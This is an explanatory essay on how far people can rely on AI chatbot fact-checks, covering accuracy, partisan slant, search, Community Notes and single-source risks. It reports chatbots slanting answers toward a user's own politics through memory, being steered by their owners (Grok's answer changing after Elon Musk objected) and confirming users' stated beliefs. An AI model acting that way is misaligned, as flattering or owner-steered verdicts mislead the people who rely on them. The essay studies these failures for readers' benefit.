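If 60 of one party's 100 claims and 40 of another's 100 are false, the invented AI, which is 90% accurate and has no lean, will call 58 of the first party's claims false and 42 of the second's. Its maker could bring both counts to 50 by reversing eight "false" verdicts for the first party and eight "true" verdicts for the second. If the maker picked these verdicts at random, nearly all of them would have been right, and the AI's accuracy would fall to about 83%.

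Grok and Perplexity may rate a higher share of Republicans' posts "inaccurate" because more of the Republican posts that people ask about are inaccurate, or because the two bots share a lean with human raters. Comparing their error rates for each party, on claims whose truth everyone can later establish, would help show which explanation is right. An AI that wrongly rejects 10% of each party's true claims treats the parties alike, even if it rates more of one party's claims "false". But if it wrongly rejects 20% of one party's true claims and 5% of the other's, it is slanted, even if both parties receive the same number of "false" verdicts.

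The left-leaning mix of cited sources has the same two possible explanations. The chatbot's selection may be slanted, or left-leaning outlets may have published more of the pages that address PolitiFact's claims. Users need to know whether the chatbot missed evidence that would have changed its verdict, and a count of outlets can't show that.

Facts alone also can't settle many political questions. Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers whose questions the Post used, told the newspaper that people have to take the facts and then add their values. Whether Ohio's unemployment rate rose last year is a question of fact, but many of the Post's questions, such as whether the country should abolish the electoral college, were mostly about values. The Post's results are therefore much better evidence about how chatbots discuss policy than about how well they check facts.

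The odds rule works only where one answer is right and the AI has a record of finding it. No one can compile such a record for "this tax is unfair", because people who agree on every fact about the tax may still disagree about fairness. The heartburn patient has a smaller version of this problem. A chatbot could have a track record on whether the tablet raises the risk of memory loss, and by how much. But whether the tablet is safe also depends on how much risk is acceptable in exchange for relief from heartburn, and a patient whose livelihood depends on memory may judge that differently from the chatbot. Separating the size of the risk from whether it is acceptable keeps the chatbot's verdict on the first from settling the second.

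Some tests combine accuracy, bias and sourcing in one figure. In May 2026, the company Forum AI reported that chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. The 36% figure is alarming, and it measures accuracy directly. The 90% figure is harder to interpret because most of the failed answers could be correct ones that cited an outlet the judges disliked.

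### What neutrality would require

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), argues that ideology had made some models inaccurate. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in images.

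The order's exception for judgements that users can readily see is its most useful part for a layperson. A disclosed lean does far less harm than a hidden one, because a user who knows about it can discount verdicts that favour that side and give full weight to those that go against it. Companies can meet this part of the order by disclosing system prompts, specifications or test results. The budget office's guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), also lets agencies ask whether a company has changed a model to satisfy a foreign government. These rules cover what the government buys, so they don't entitle the heartburn patient to any of this information.

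Critics on the left see the order as steering in the other direction. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and counts ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of it. Researchers study both, and a company that wanted federal contracts might train its model to dismiss evidence for them. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, accepts the order's aim but points out that vendors can evaluate themselves, and that the government kept expanding its use of Grok after the "white genocide" episode.

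Brookings argues that true neutrality is unattainable whatever the government demands, because training data contains opinions, users bring their own, and a moderate position is still a position. Many scholars also argue that presenting both sides tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Gemini gave arguments on both sides even when the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. No other model offered any argument for conquest. Budak says neutrality is only one of the values people care about, and she worries more about harm to vulnerable groups.

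Those who want neutrality can answer that it needn't be perfect. Models differ a great deal in how one-sided they are, so a company can do better or worse even if none can be perfect. In Hall's study, 10,000 Americans judged AI answers and preferred neutral ones even to those that favoured their own party. Harrison (2025) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that a short additional instruction made many models more neutral.

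The two sides disagree less about checking facts than about discussing policy. Someone who thinks neutrality on abortion is impossible can still ask an AI to demand equally strong evidence from both sides of the abortion debate when it checks a statistic. That requirement is narrower than neutrality, and an AI could meet it while giving the two sides very different numbers of "false" verdicts. Values would still influence the choice of which statistics to check and which to mention unprompted.

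### An AI that leans toward its user

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that people mean different things by "neutral" and that the solution was to let users personalise ChatGPT. The company says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that its settings for tone and style don't change the facts. But personalisation can slant answers towards each user's own views, which makes the slant hard for that user to notice.

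The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT's memory of past conversations changes the political slant of its answers. In the four days before the 2026 midterms, the Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states send the same political questions from their own accounts. ChatGPT answered each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges from different companies rated the slant from −3 (Democratic) to +3 (Republican) without being told which answers had used memory.

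With memory on, answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than a tenth of a point on that scale. The difference seemed to come from emphasis, since the researchers found no substantial change in tone or cited sources. Individual answers can shift more than the average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a balanced answer with memory off and an endorsement of the Democratic candidate with memory on. But two answers to the same question can differ by chance, so this one case is weak evidence that memory caused the endorsement.

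The questions were mostly about candidates and policies, and a model may be less able to tailor its answer to the user on a plain matter of fact. Emotional wording may have a stronger effect than memory. In OpenAI's own test, answers to neutral or mildly slanted questions showed little or no bias, while charged questions produced moderate bias. Charged liberal questions had the largest effect.

The calculation for steering also applies here. If there is a 30% chance that an AI will confirm whatever the user seems to believe, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while its disagreement still has a ratio of 9. A patient who writes "I'm sure this tablet is ruining my memory" should therefore give more weight to an answer of "false" than to one of "true". This holds for the AI's first answer, before the user argues with it.

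### Tests a user can run

The easiest way for users to guard against an AI that agrees with them is to hide their own view. The patient can turn memory off, open a new conversation and ask "does this tablet affect memory?" They can also ask twice more, once as someone who believes the post and once as someone who thinks it is nonsense. If the verdict changes to match the belief they state, the AI is responding to the user more than to the evidence. Users are never completely hidden, though, because models can often see their name and rough location even with memory off. This test also won't detect a position that the company has trained into the model for everyone, since that position doesn't depend on who is asking.

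Checking opposite claims can reveal other biases. The patient could ask the AI, in separate conversations, to check the claim that the tablet damages memory and the claim that it leaves memory unharmed. An AI that calls both false is biased toward answering "false". But an AI trained to defend medicines would call the first claim false and the second true, and so would an unsteered AI if the tablet is harmless, so those answers wouldn't show the patient which kind of AI gave them.

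Swapping the subject of a claim is a better test for a trained position. A voter can take a claim about one party's spending and put the other party's name in it, and the patient can ask the same question about a herbal heartburn remedy. Different verdicts don't prove a slant, because the facts about two parties or two remedies usually differ. To keep the facts the same, the patient could describe an invented study in which people who took a treatment had slightly more memory problems, calling the treatment a standard tablet in one conversation and a herbal remedy in another. Each time, the patient should ask how strong the evidence is from that study alone, since earlier research on the tablet, for example, could justify a different answer. If the AI still calls the study "only a correlation" for the tablet and "a worrying sign" for the herb, it is probably applying two standards.

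Users can also ask for the strongest evidence against the verdict. Anthropic wants Claude to describe each side's view in a way that side would recognise, which it calls passing the Ideological Turing Test. A person who holds one of the views can judge how well it is described and ask someone who disagrees to judge the description of the other. On the tablet, the patient could check whether the opposing case includes the study that the post relied on. If the chatbot leaves out the best-known evidence for the post, its verdict of "false" deserves less weight. A full and fair opposing case is only mildly reassuring, because Grok 4 got 96% for arguing both sides in Anthropic's test, but a later Grok gave one-sided answers to nearly three-quarters of the Post's questions.

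Suppose these tests together would expose a trained position half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the AI passes them all, the patient's suspicion that it has one should fall from 30% to about 18%. A "false" verdict then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, and the patient's confidence in it rises from 72% to 78%.

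## Deciding how far to rely on one verdict

A patient whose chatbot has passed those tests is about 78% confident that the post about the tablet is false. Whether that is enough to act on depends on the patient's other options and how much harm a mistake would do. Even a very accurate chatbot may be a poor choice for someone who can easily ask a pharmacist, but people whose other sources are worse may still do best with a chatbot that is often wrong. People who don't ask an AI can search the web, look for a professional fact-check, wait for a crowd-written note, or leave the matter undecided.

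### Searching for yourself

Social media companies, charities and governments encourage people to search the web when they doubt a story. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice with Americans. Participants judged popular news articles, and the researchers told some participants to search first. In most of the experiments, participants judged the articles within three days of publication. Professional fact-checkers judged the same articles, and their most common verdict counted as the right answer.

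In all five experiments, searching made people more likely to believe false articles. The table gives the rise, in percentage points, in how often people called an article true:

| Experiment | False articles | True articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, one told to search | 5.7 | 7.2 |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | 7.1 | 2.1 |
| 3. As 2, but three to six months after publication | 6.6 | 4.7 |
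| 4. As 2, but only articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| 5. Separate groups, one required to use Google | 10.7 | 15.0 |

In the first experiment, people who had not been told to search believed about 30% of the false articles, so searching made that mistake roughly a fifth more common. In the second, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false changed their answer to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to "false".

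The results for true articles matter just as much. In the first and fifth experiments, belief in true articles rose more than belief in false ones, so searching made people more likely to believe articles in general without making them worse at telling true from false. Searching looks more harmful in the other three experiments, but nobody in them judged an article twice without searching in between, so we can't tell how much their answers would have changed anyway.

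The trouble comes partly from the words people search for. Researchers call a topic or phrase a *data void* when a search engine finds little about it except unreliable pages. One of the false articles warned of an "engineered famine". Searches for "famine" without "engineered" returned no unreliable sites, but 63% of searches for "engineered famine" returned at least one. About 9% of all queries copied an article's headline or web address. When the article was false, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable site in the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries.

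Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025), in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, reanalysed the queries from the fifth experiment. People who rejected a false article had searched more times and borrowed fewer words from its headline. In a new study, the researchers had 200 people search for information about one of four new false articles. Of these, 59.2% identified the article as false, 31.3% believed it and the rest couldn't decide. Everyone searched and every article was false, so these figures don't show whether searching helped. Some participants also saw a tip. Among those advised to read all the search results before writing a query, 77.8% got the right answer, compared with 60% of those who saw no tip. This is promising, but with about 40 people in each group the difference could be due to chance, and the other three tips didn't help.

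Searching works better when reliable pages are easy to find. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after looking the subject up. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people in the UK research topics such as immigration and climate change with either a search engine or one of three chatbots. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for the search engine users.

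So on much-discussed subjects, people lose little accuracy by asking a chatbot instead of searching, and save a little time. We can learn less from the experiment about fresh rumours, because its chatbots mostly lacked web search. Many search engines also now show AI summaries, so someone who searches instead of asking a chatbot may still be reading an AI's answer. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that these summaries can shift people's opinions.

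A chatbot that writes its own search queries might avoid some data voids. When Elsweiler and colleagues had a language model write queries about the false articles from the fifth experiment, the queries shared few words with the headlines and returned results from more reputable sites than people had found. But the comparison wasn't fair, because by then the articles were more than two years old and search engines had probably demoted many of the bad pages.

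Searching for yourself might make you better at it, while chatbots don't seem to teach that skill. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a month-long study, found that talking to an AI about news stories made people believe fewer false ones but didn't make them better at spotting false stories on their own. Aslett's experiments give little reason to expect that a month of searching would have taught them more.

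### Professional fact-checks

If a professional fact-check exists, it is usually better than a chatbot's verdict. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline, some saw a human fact-check, and a control group saw neither. The researchers measured *discernment*, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed.

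ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines, but people who saw its verdicts were no better than the control group at telling true headlines from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

ChatGPT's weakness was with true headlines:

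| ChatGPT's verdict | 20 true headlines | 20 false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

People were 12.8 percentage points less likely than the control group to believe the four true headlines that the AI fact-checker called false. They were also 9.1 points more likely to believe the two false headlines it was unsure about.

DeVerna and colleagues count both effects as harm, but the second is less clearly a failure of reasoning. In this test ChatGPT was 6.5 times as likely to be unsure about a true headline as about a false one, so "unsure" was fairly good evidence that a headline was true. A reader who treated every "false" as false and everything else as true would have been right on 34 of the 40 headlines, but readers had no way of knowing to interpret the verdicts this way.

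The rule itself isn't worth remembering, because it fits 40 headlines and one old model, which often said it had no information about whether an event had happened. A chatbot with web search will be unsure about different things. The distinction between an AI's accuracy and its users' accuracy does carry over to other systems. A company can report an impressive accuracy figure for its AI even if using it doesn't make people more accurate. Newer systems seem to help their users more, as the experiment in *@Grok Is This True?* found.

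Participants in the 2024 experiment had a human fact-check for every headline, but people outside a laboratory do not. Professional checks often take days or weeks to appear, most false stories never get one, and checks that confirm a true story are even rarer. Meta announced in 2025 that it was ending its professional fact-checking programme in the United States (AFP, *Hey chatbot, is this true?*). If the patient finds a professional check of the exact claim about the tablet, they should read it and give it more weight than the chatbot's verdict. Failing to find one is almost no evidence about whether the claim is true.

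### Notes from the crowd

Community Notes on X are no easier to find. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok to verify. When they collected the data months later, only 3.3% of the posts, and 4.7% of those about health and medicine, displayed a note. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request to Grok.

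X's rules also allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading, so notes cannot correct readers who doubt a true post. About half of the posts that people question seem to be true, but X displayed none of the 2,981 notes in which contributors said that a questioned post was *not* misleading.

A displayed note is still fair evidence that a post is false. Among posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% had a note, compared with 1.6% of those it judged true. If Grok's verdicts were all correct, a note would have a likelihood ratio of about 4.4 and would raise the probability that an average questioned post is false from 50% to 81%. Grok's mistakes probably shrink the difference between the two groups, so the real ratio may be higher. The absence of a note has a ratio of only about 1.06 in favour of the post being true, so it gives little reason to treat the post as approved.

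AI can increase the number of notes. Li and Bakker had an AI write 1,614 notes on X and compared them with 1,332 notes by people on the same set of posts. Politically neutral raters scored the AI's notes about 10 points higher, on a base of 78.5 out of 100. The advantage was smaller among raters nearer either political extreme, and it shrank more steeply on the right. X displayed 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones, at least partly because the AI could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes arrived later and collected fewer ratings.

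These ratings measure helpfulness, not accuracy. Raters who found fault with a note tagged it as "incorrect" about equally often for the AI's notes (24.0%) and human ones (22.6%). They preferred the AI's sources and neutral language, but were more likely to say that its notes weren't needed, often because the post being corrected was a joke.

The patient could treat a note as a second opinion, but perhaps not as an independent one. Li and Bakker's AI used Grok for research, and 2.6% of the human-written notes in their sample linked to Grok. They also cite a report in Indicator that eight AI bots were writing half of all Community Notes by May 2026. People still decide which notes appear, as *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) stresses, and that adds a check that a chatbot's private answer lacks. Still, if the patient has already asked Grok,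 a note that agrees with its answer may also rely on Grok.

For many claims, the realistic choice is therefore between a chatbot, a search and doing nothing. The format may matter less than one would expect. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared a chatbot, a fixed text and a set of links in India, Singapore and the United States. All three reduced people's willingness to share false claims by about the same small amount.

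### Where the claim started

As the doctor's warning showed, what someone should believe after a verdict depends on what they had reason to believe before it. The table applies this to a verdict of "false" from the hypothetical AI. The last column assumes a 30% chance that the AI's maker has steered it towards that answer.

| Claim | Chance that it is false, beforehand | After "false" | After "false", with possible steering |
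|---|---|---|---|
| From a site known for hoaxes | 90% | 99% | 96% |
| From an average questioned post on X | 50% | 90% | 72% |
| From a reliable news report | 10% | 50% | 22% |
| From a standard textbook | 1% | 8% | 2.5% |

Counting cases explains the row for the reliable report, which surprises most people. Out of 1,000 such reports, 900 are true and 100 are false. The AI correctly labels 90 of the false reports as false, but it also mislabels a tenth of the true ones, another 90, as false. Its "false" verdicts on reports from this source are therefore wrong half the time, even though 90% of its verdicts overall are right. After such a verdict, the reader should be less confident in the report but shouldn't reject it on the AI's word alone.

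The starting figure is a guess, and people tend to guess in their own favour. It should rest on evidence about whether the claim is true, such as how often the source has had to correct itself, whether the source was in a position to know, and whether the claim fits with what is already well established, and not on how much the person would hate it to be true. It also helps to settle on a figure before asking the AI, since it is hard to remember afterwards what you thought. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data from the experiment with 40 headlines, similarly recommends that the person and the AI judge the claim separately before anyone combines their answers.

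The calculation goes wrong if the AI has already taken the same evidence into account. A chatbot's verdict deserves more weight than the table gives it if the chatbot has read the news report, found the official document behind it and noticed that the reporter misread a figure. It deserves much less if the chatbot calls this morning's report false without having searched the web. Users can often tell which has happened by checking whether the answer mentions the report.

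### What a mistake would cost

How confident you are and how confident you need to be are different matters. Suppose the tablet really does damage memory and the patient dismisses the warning. That is a much worse mistake than giving up a harmless tablet and having heartburn for a while. If dismissing a true warning costs nine times as much as believing a false one, the patient should dismiss the warning only if they are more than 90% confident that it is false:

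confidence needed to dismiss = cost of dismissing a true warning ÷ (cost of dismissing a true warning + cost of believing a false one)

With harms of 9 and 1, the threshold is 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, it would be 50%. When the invented AI rates an average questioned post "false", the probability that the post is false is exactly 90%, so the verdict alone gives the patient no reason to prefer either course. A patient who is 78% sure the warning is false should not dismiss it, but should still think it is probably false, because the harms affect what to do rather than how likely the claim is.

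Patients seldom have to choose straight away, and the same numbers show when another check is worthwhile. If a needless week of heartburn counts as 1 and the harm from ignoring a true warning counts as 9, then at 90% confidence the average harm from either choice is 0.9. If the patient first asks a pharmacist who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the AI's, and follows the pharmacist's answer, the average harm falls to 0.18. The visit saves the equivalent of about five days of heartburn, so it is worthwhile for a patient with a pharmacy nearby.

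If the patient were already 99% confident, the visit would save nothing. Even if the pharmacist said that the warning was true, the patient's confidence that it was false would fall only to about 92%, which is still above the threshold, and they would dismiss it anyway. A further check is worth having only if one of its possible answers would change what you do. (This assumes that the costs are right. Someone taking the tablet for a serious ulcer has more to lose by stopping, and shouldn't stop a prescribed medicine because of a post or a chatbot.)

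A person who has gone through all this can *defer*, which means believing the verdict and acting on it without checking further. They can *lean*, which means becoming somewhat more confident and relying on the verdict only where a mistake would do little harm. Or they can *suspend judgement*, which means leaving the claim open and not passing it on. The boundaries between the three are vague, and the threshold for each depends on the stakes.

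### A settled scientific claim

A parent reads that leftover antibiotics will clear up a child's cold faster. A chatbot answers "false", gives its confidence as 98% and links to a national health service's page on colds.

AI fact-checkers have a good record on this kind of question. Health and medicine was among the subjects where Li and Bakker's AI did best compared with human note-writers, which they attribute to the supply of authoritative sources. The invented AI's ratio of 9 looks cautious for a question with the same answer on thousands of medical pages.

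The chatbot's 98% confidence adds little, because the parent doesn't know how often it is right when it gives that figure. The verdict goes against a popular belief, which is slightly reassuring because an AI that was merely repeating a common myth would have answered "true".

The parent can easily open the source page and read that antibiotics don't work on colds because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria. The chatbot probably learned its answer from pages like this one, so the parent shouldn't count the page and the verdict as separate evidence, but the page is strong enough alone. If the health service's standing advice has a likelihood ratio of 50, which seems modest, a parent who started at even odds should be 98% confident that the claim is false. A parent who started out 80% sure that antibiotics help, after hearing so from a grandmother for years, should still reach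 93%.

Asking a second chatbot would add very little, because it would draw on the same guidance. A company afraid of lawsuits might have steered its chatbot to warn people against using leftover medicine, whether or not the medicine works. But the company didn't write the health service's page, so this suspicion hardly matters once the parent has read that page.

The consequences of a mistake also favor deferring to the verdict. Wrongly believing the claim exposes a child to side effects for no benefit, which is worse than the few extra days of sniffles that result from wrongly dismissing it. The parent would be right to dismiss the claim even if well under 50% confident that it is false, and so can defer even without opening the page.

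### A breaking-news image

The war that began with the attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 lasted until a ceasefire on 8 April. According to ASL19, governments, journalists and influencers pushed competing accounts of it from the start. During those weeks, someone on X might see a photograph of a burning airport a few minutes after it appears and tag Grok, which replies within a minute that the photograph is real and shows that morning's strike.

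Grok's general record is weak evidence about this case. Only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data were about whether an image or video was authentic, so a figure for all requests could look good even if Grok did badly on pictures. The evidence on pictures is discouraging. Most of the errors that Full Fact recorded before publishing its fact-checks concerned images or videos. Li and Bakker's AI had little or no advantage over human writers on posts about AI-generated content, and it lacked tools such as reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture.

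The user probably has no record of their own of how often the fact-checker has been right. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) found in *Asking Grok* that 76.8% of the users in their sample had called on Grok only once. If we guess that Grok is right about 60% of real photographs and 60% of fakes, its verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and should raise the user's confidence in that verdict from 50% to 60%. A confident tone in the reply shouldn't raise it further.

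The user also has few sources to open, because minutes after an event Grok can cite little except other posts, which may repeat the same photograph. A reverse image search can prove that the photograph doesn't show this morning's strike if it finds an older copy, but finding none proves little, since a picture generated an hour ago wouldn't have one.

Independent sources are just as scarce. Another chatbot would look at the same posts, and a web search using the post's wording could lead into a data void. A crowd note would probably take hours, and only 3.0% of the questioned posts about war and geopolitics ever displayed one. Grok's owner might have views about the war, but this verdict is already so weak that the possibility of steering is hardly any reason to discount it further.

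The user should suspend judgement. Waiting does them almost no harm, while sharing a fake could mislead all their followers. They can ask Grok again the next day, when journalists may have traced the photograph and published reports that Grok can find.

The decision would be different in two cases. If Grok had said that the photograph was from 2019 and linked to the original, the user could open the link, compare the pictures and believe what they saw. If the user lived beside the airport, they should look for official warnings and be ready to leave long before they were 60% sure, because ignoring a real attack would be far worse than making an unnecessary journey.

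### A contested policy claim

A voter reads that raising the city's minimum wage "will destroy thousands of jobs". The chatbot says this is mostly false and that moderate rises have had little effect on employment.

It is hard to say what a good record would be here, because economists have argued about minimum wages for decades and a tester has no agreed list of right answers. Luettgau's participants did learn about policy from chatbots, but the researchers had chosen statements they could classify as true or false. AIs also differ on which claims they count as "mixed". When Wack and Warren gave Perplexity a sample of posts that Grok had rated as mixed, it reached a verdict on 167 of them and called 100 accurate. The voter might reasonably suppose that the chatbot is right 70% of the time on questions like this, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.3.

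The voter should be less impressed by a verdict stated with very high confidence. If specialists who have read all the studies still disagree, a chatbot verdict given with 97% confidence probably leaves out part of the dispute. A verdict like "Probably exaggerated, though it depends on the size of the rise" would be a better sign.

The voter can look for an article that reviews many studies and read its conclusions. They don't need to follow the statistics to see whether the chatbot mentioned only the studies on one side.

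Steering and unintended leanings matter more here than in the other two cases because the political parties divide on this issue. A 30% chance that the chatbot would reject the claim whatever the evidence lowers the ratio from 2.3 to about 1.5, so a voter who started at even odds reaches only 61% confidence in the verdict. The most useful second opinion would come from a chatbot that, if it leans at all, leans the other way. If that chatbot also calls the claim mostly false, and the two make their ordinary mistakes independently, the voter's confidence rises to 78%. Chatbots share many of their mistakes, so about 70% is more realistic.

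That is enough reason for the voter to think the claim is probably exaggerated and to stop repeating it, but not to tell a friend who runs a café that she has nothing to worry about. It would be better to ask a narrower question, such as whether employment in the city's restaurants fell in the year after the last rise. A chatbot can answer that with a link to the official figures, and once the voter has checked the link, they can defer on that point. The figures won't show what would have happened without the rise, so the voter's view of the larger claim should remain tentative. The voter also can't use any of these percentages to decide whether higher pay for many people would be worth the loss of some jobs.

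## What evidence would justify reliance by a whole public

The parent with the leftover antibiotics and the voter reading about the minimum wage can each be right to rely on a chatbot up to a point. That alone doesn't show that a health service should send all its patients to one, or that a social network should put an AI's verdict under every post, because such policies carry risks that an individual user doesn't have to weigh.

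### One source for everybody

Suppose 1,001 people in a town want to know whether the same claim is true. If they all ask the invented AI, each has a 10% chance of a wrong verdict. If each asks a different source, equally accurate and independent of the rest, each still has a 10% chance, so nobody has a selfish reason to prefer either arrangement. But with the single AI there is a 10% chance that the whole town is wrong. With 1,001 separate sources, about 100 people will be wrong, and the chance that most of them are is practically zero. The table includes some cases in between, with the town split about evenly among the sources:

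| Independent sources, each right 90% of the time | Chance that most people are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 11 | 0.03% |
| 1,001 | practically zero |

If each AI is wrong about 10% of claims and its users believe it, an AI with more than half the users keeps the chance that most people are wrong about a claim at 10%, however many rivals it has. Rivals also help less if they make the same mistakes. If all the AIs shared six of every ten errors, no number of them could bring that chance below 6%.

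The average number of wrong beliefs is the same in every row. Where a mistake harms only the person who makes it, as when someone stops taking a useful tablet, a single source does no more damage overall than many sources, and its owner can correct everyone's answer at once. A single source is worse when people decide together, as in an election, because its mistakes can mislead a majority, which the remaining voters cannot outvote. It also makes errors harder to find, because neighbours who compare answers will confirm each other's mistake, whereas with many sources someone who has a wrong verdict will soon meet a neighbour who heard the opposite.

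Relying on a single source also gives its owner a great deal of power. Grok's answer about the biggest threat to Western civilisation changed overnight after Elon Musk objected to it. If the town used eleven separate sources equally, someone would have to alter six of them to change most people's verdicts.

Few users would notice such a change. In a September 2025 survey of 4,189 British adults by the consumer organisation Which?, about half of AI users said they trusted the information to a "great" or "reasonable" extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. One in five always or often relied on AI for medical advice. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that people follow wrong advice from automated systems either because they miss the signs of an error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own. A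 user who catches a mistake in a private chat has no way to warn others who got the same answer.

Heavy reliance could make the AI less accurate. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) warns of feedback loops in which people and AI systems draw on each other's output and the range of ideas narrows. In Full Fact's trial, chatbots made far fewer errors once a human fact-check was online. If the public stopped paying for fact-checkers because it had a chatbot, the chatbot's past record would overstate its future accuracy.

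### Whether novices can choose whom to trust

These risks would be smaller if each user could tell a good source from a bad one. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (*Erkenntnis*, 2024), Levy argues that novices can't do this in the way Goldman hoped.

Levy accepts that Goldman's five kinds of evidence separate good experts from bad ones, but applying them to a live dispute takes expertise. For example, a novice should discount experts who merely copy each other, but scientists rightly depend on each other all the time. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust, and would doubt a hypothesis that conflicted with it. Only someone who knows the field can tell this healthy dependence from groupthink.

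Track records can also be hard for a layperson to judge. A driver can see that the new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Sometimes even experts can't agree on the record. Levy cites estimates that the 2008 recession caused at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, but also evidence that total deaths tend to fall during recessions.

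Philosophers call it *epistemic trespassing* when an expert passes judgement on a question in someone else's field. For example, a virologist might judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Such judgements are usually unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who decides which experts are independent or unbiased is also trespassing, with less preparation than the expert has.

Levy argues that people use Goldman's criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities and established newspapers will trust the experts those institutions endorse. A climate sceptic does the same with different institutions, and may be no less careful. If so, an audit of a chatbot would persuade only people who already trust the auditor.

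Levy therefore wants to improve the signals people receive instead of giving them more advice. When societies grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, regulation, trade associations and stock exchanges partly replaced reputation. Levy thinks we urgently need equivalents for information, which would give reliable sources more reach than unreliable ones.

Defenders of Goldman can reply that a weak cue may still favour one source over another. Suppose good experts show some cue 90% of the time and bad ones 60%. The cue's likelihood ratio is 1.5, and three independent cues of that strength would raise a novice's probability that a source is good from 50% to 77%. Levy concedes that the criteria filter out some bad testimony, and that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because the novice can build on what both sides accept. But Levy thinks disputes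 tend to persist where the cues don't help. The sceptics' side has professors and prizes too, so it may also show the cue 90% of the time, which would make the ratio 1.

That seems right about climate change and lockdowns. It is less convincing about most of what people ask chatbots, because nobody is spending money to obscure the answers to everyday questions such as what caused last night's power cut.

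Comparisons can also show which chatbot is more accurate when the answer key contains errors. Suppose chatbot A matches the key on 92 of 100 true-or-false claims and chatbot B on 78, and the key is wrong about five unknown claims. Each error can inflate A's 14-claim lead by at most two, so A actually judged at least four more claims correctly than B. A novice can work this out without knowing any of the subjects, but has to trust that the key contains no more than five errors. Levy would be right to call that extending trust, but it requires much less trust than accepting the chatbot's verdicts.

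### Competing go-betweens or a central AI

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper, argues that the public is better served when *knowledge intermediaries* challenge one another than when a central AI decides what counts as misinformation. Knowledge intermediaries carry information from experts to the public, and include journalists, podcasters and campaign groups.

One argument is that the designers of an AI fact-checker face a circular problem. To know that the claims it flags are false, they must know that it selects them reliably, but they can only know this if they already know that the claims are false. Expert consensus only partly solves the problem, because it changes and its most secure examples, such as that the Sun is a star, have little to do with politics.

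Another argument is that an accurate correction may not persuade people unless it addresses why they believed the claim. The paper's example is the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency has received reports of about 0.001 deaths per 100 doses of COVID-19 vaccine, and the vaccine did not necessarily cause those deaths. But a verdict of "misleading" doesn't explain why the phrase appeals to a particular audience. People whom public institutions have treated badly may have reasons for distrust that a journalist they know would address and an AI might miss. If an AI removes the claim, rival intermediaries also lose the chance to find out why people believed it.

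The paper acknowledges a "symmetry problem": bad intermediaries can copy whatever good ones do to win trust. According to the paper, there is usually no neutral way to tell them apart, and pretending to have one is worse than leaving them to argue. This is a serious weakness, since Levy's climate sceptics already have plenty of intermediaries.

The circularity is also weaker than the paper suggests, because later events settle many claims without relying on anyone's selection process, as when the statistics office publishes its figures. Testing a small share of an AI's decisions can also be enough to measure its error rate, although the paper objects that designers can test only a tiny share. A random sample of 1,000 verdicts measures an error rate of 10% to within about two percentage points, whether the AI has given a million verdicts or a billion. Sampling can't identify which of the other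 verdicts are wrong or predict how the AI will handle next month's news, so public argument is still needed for both.

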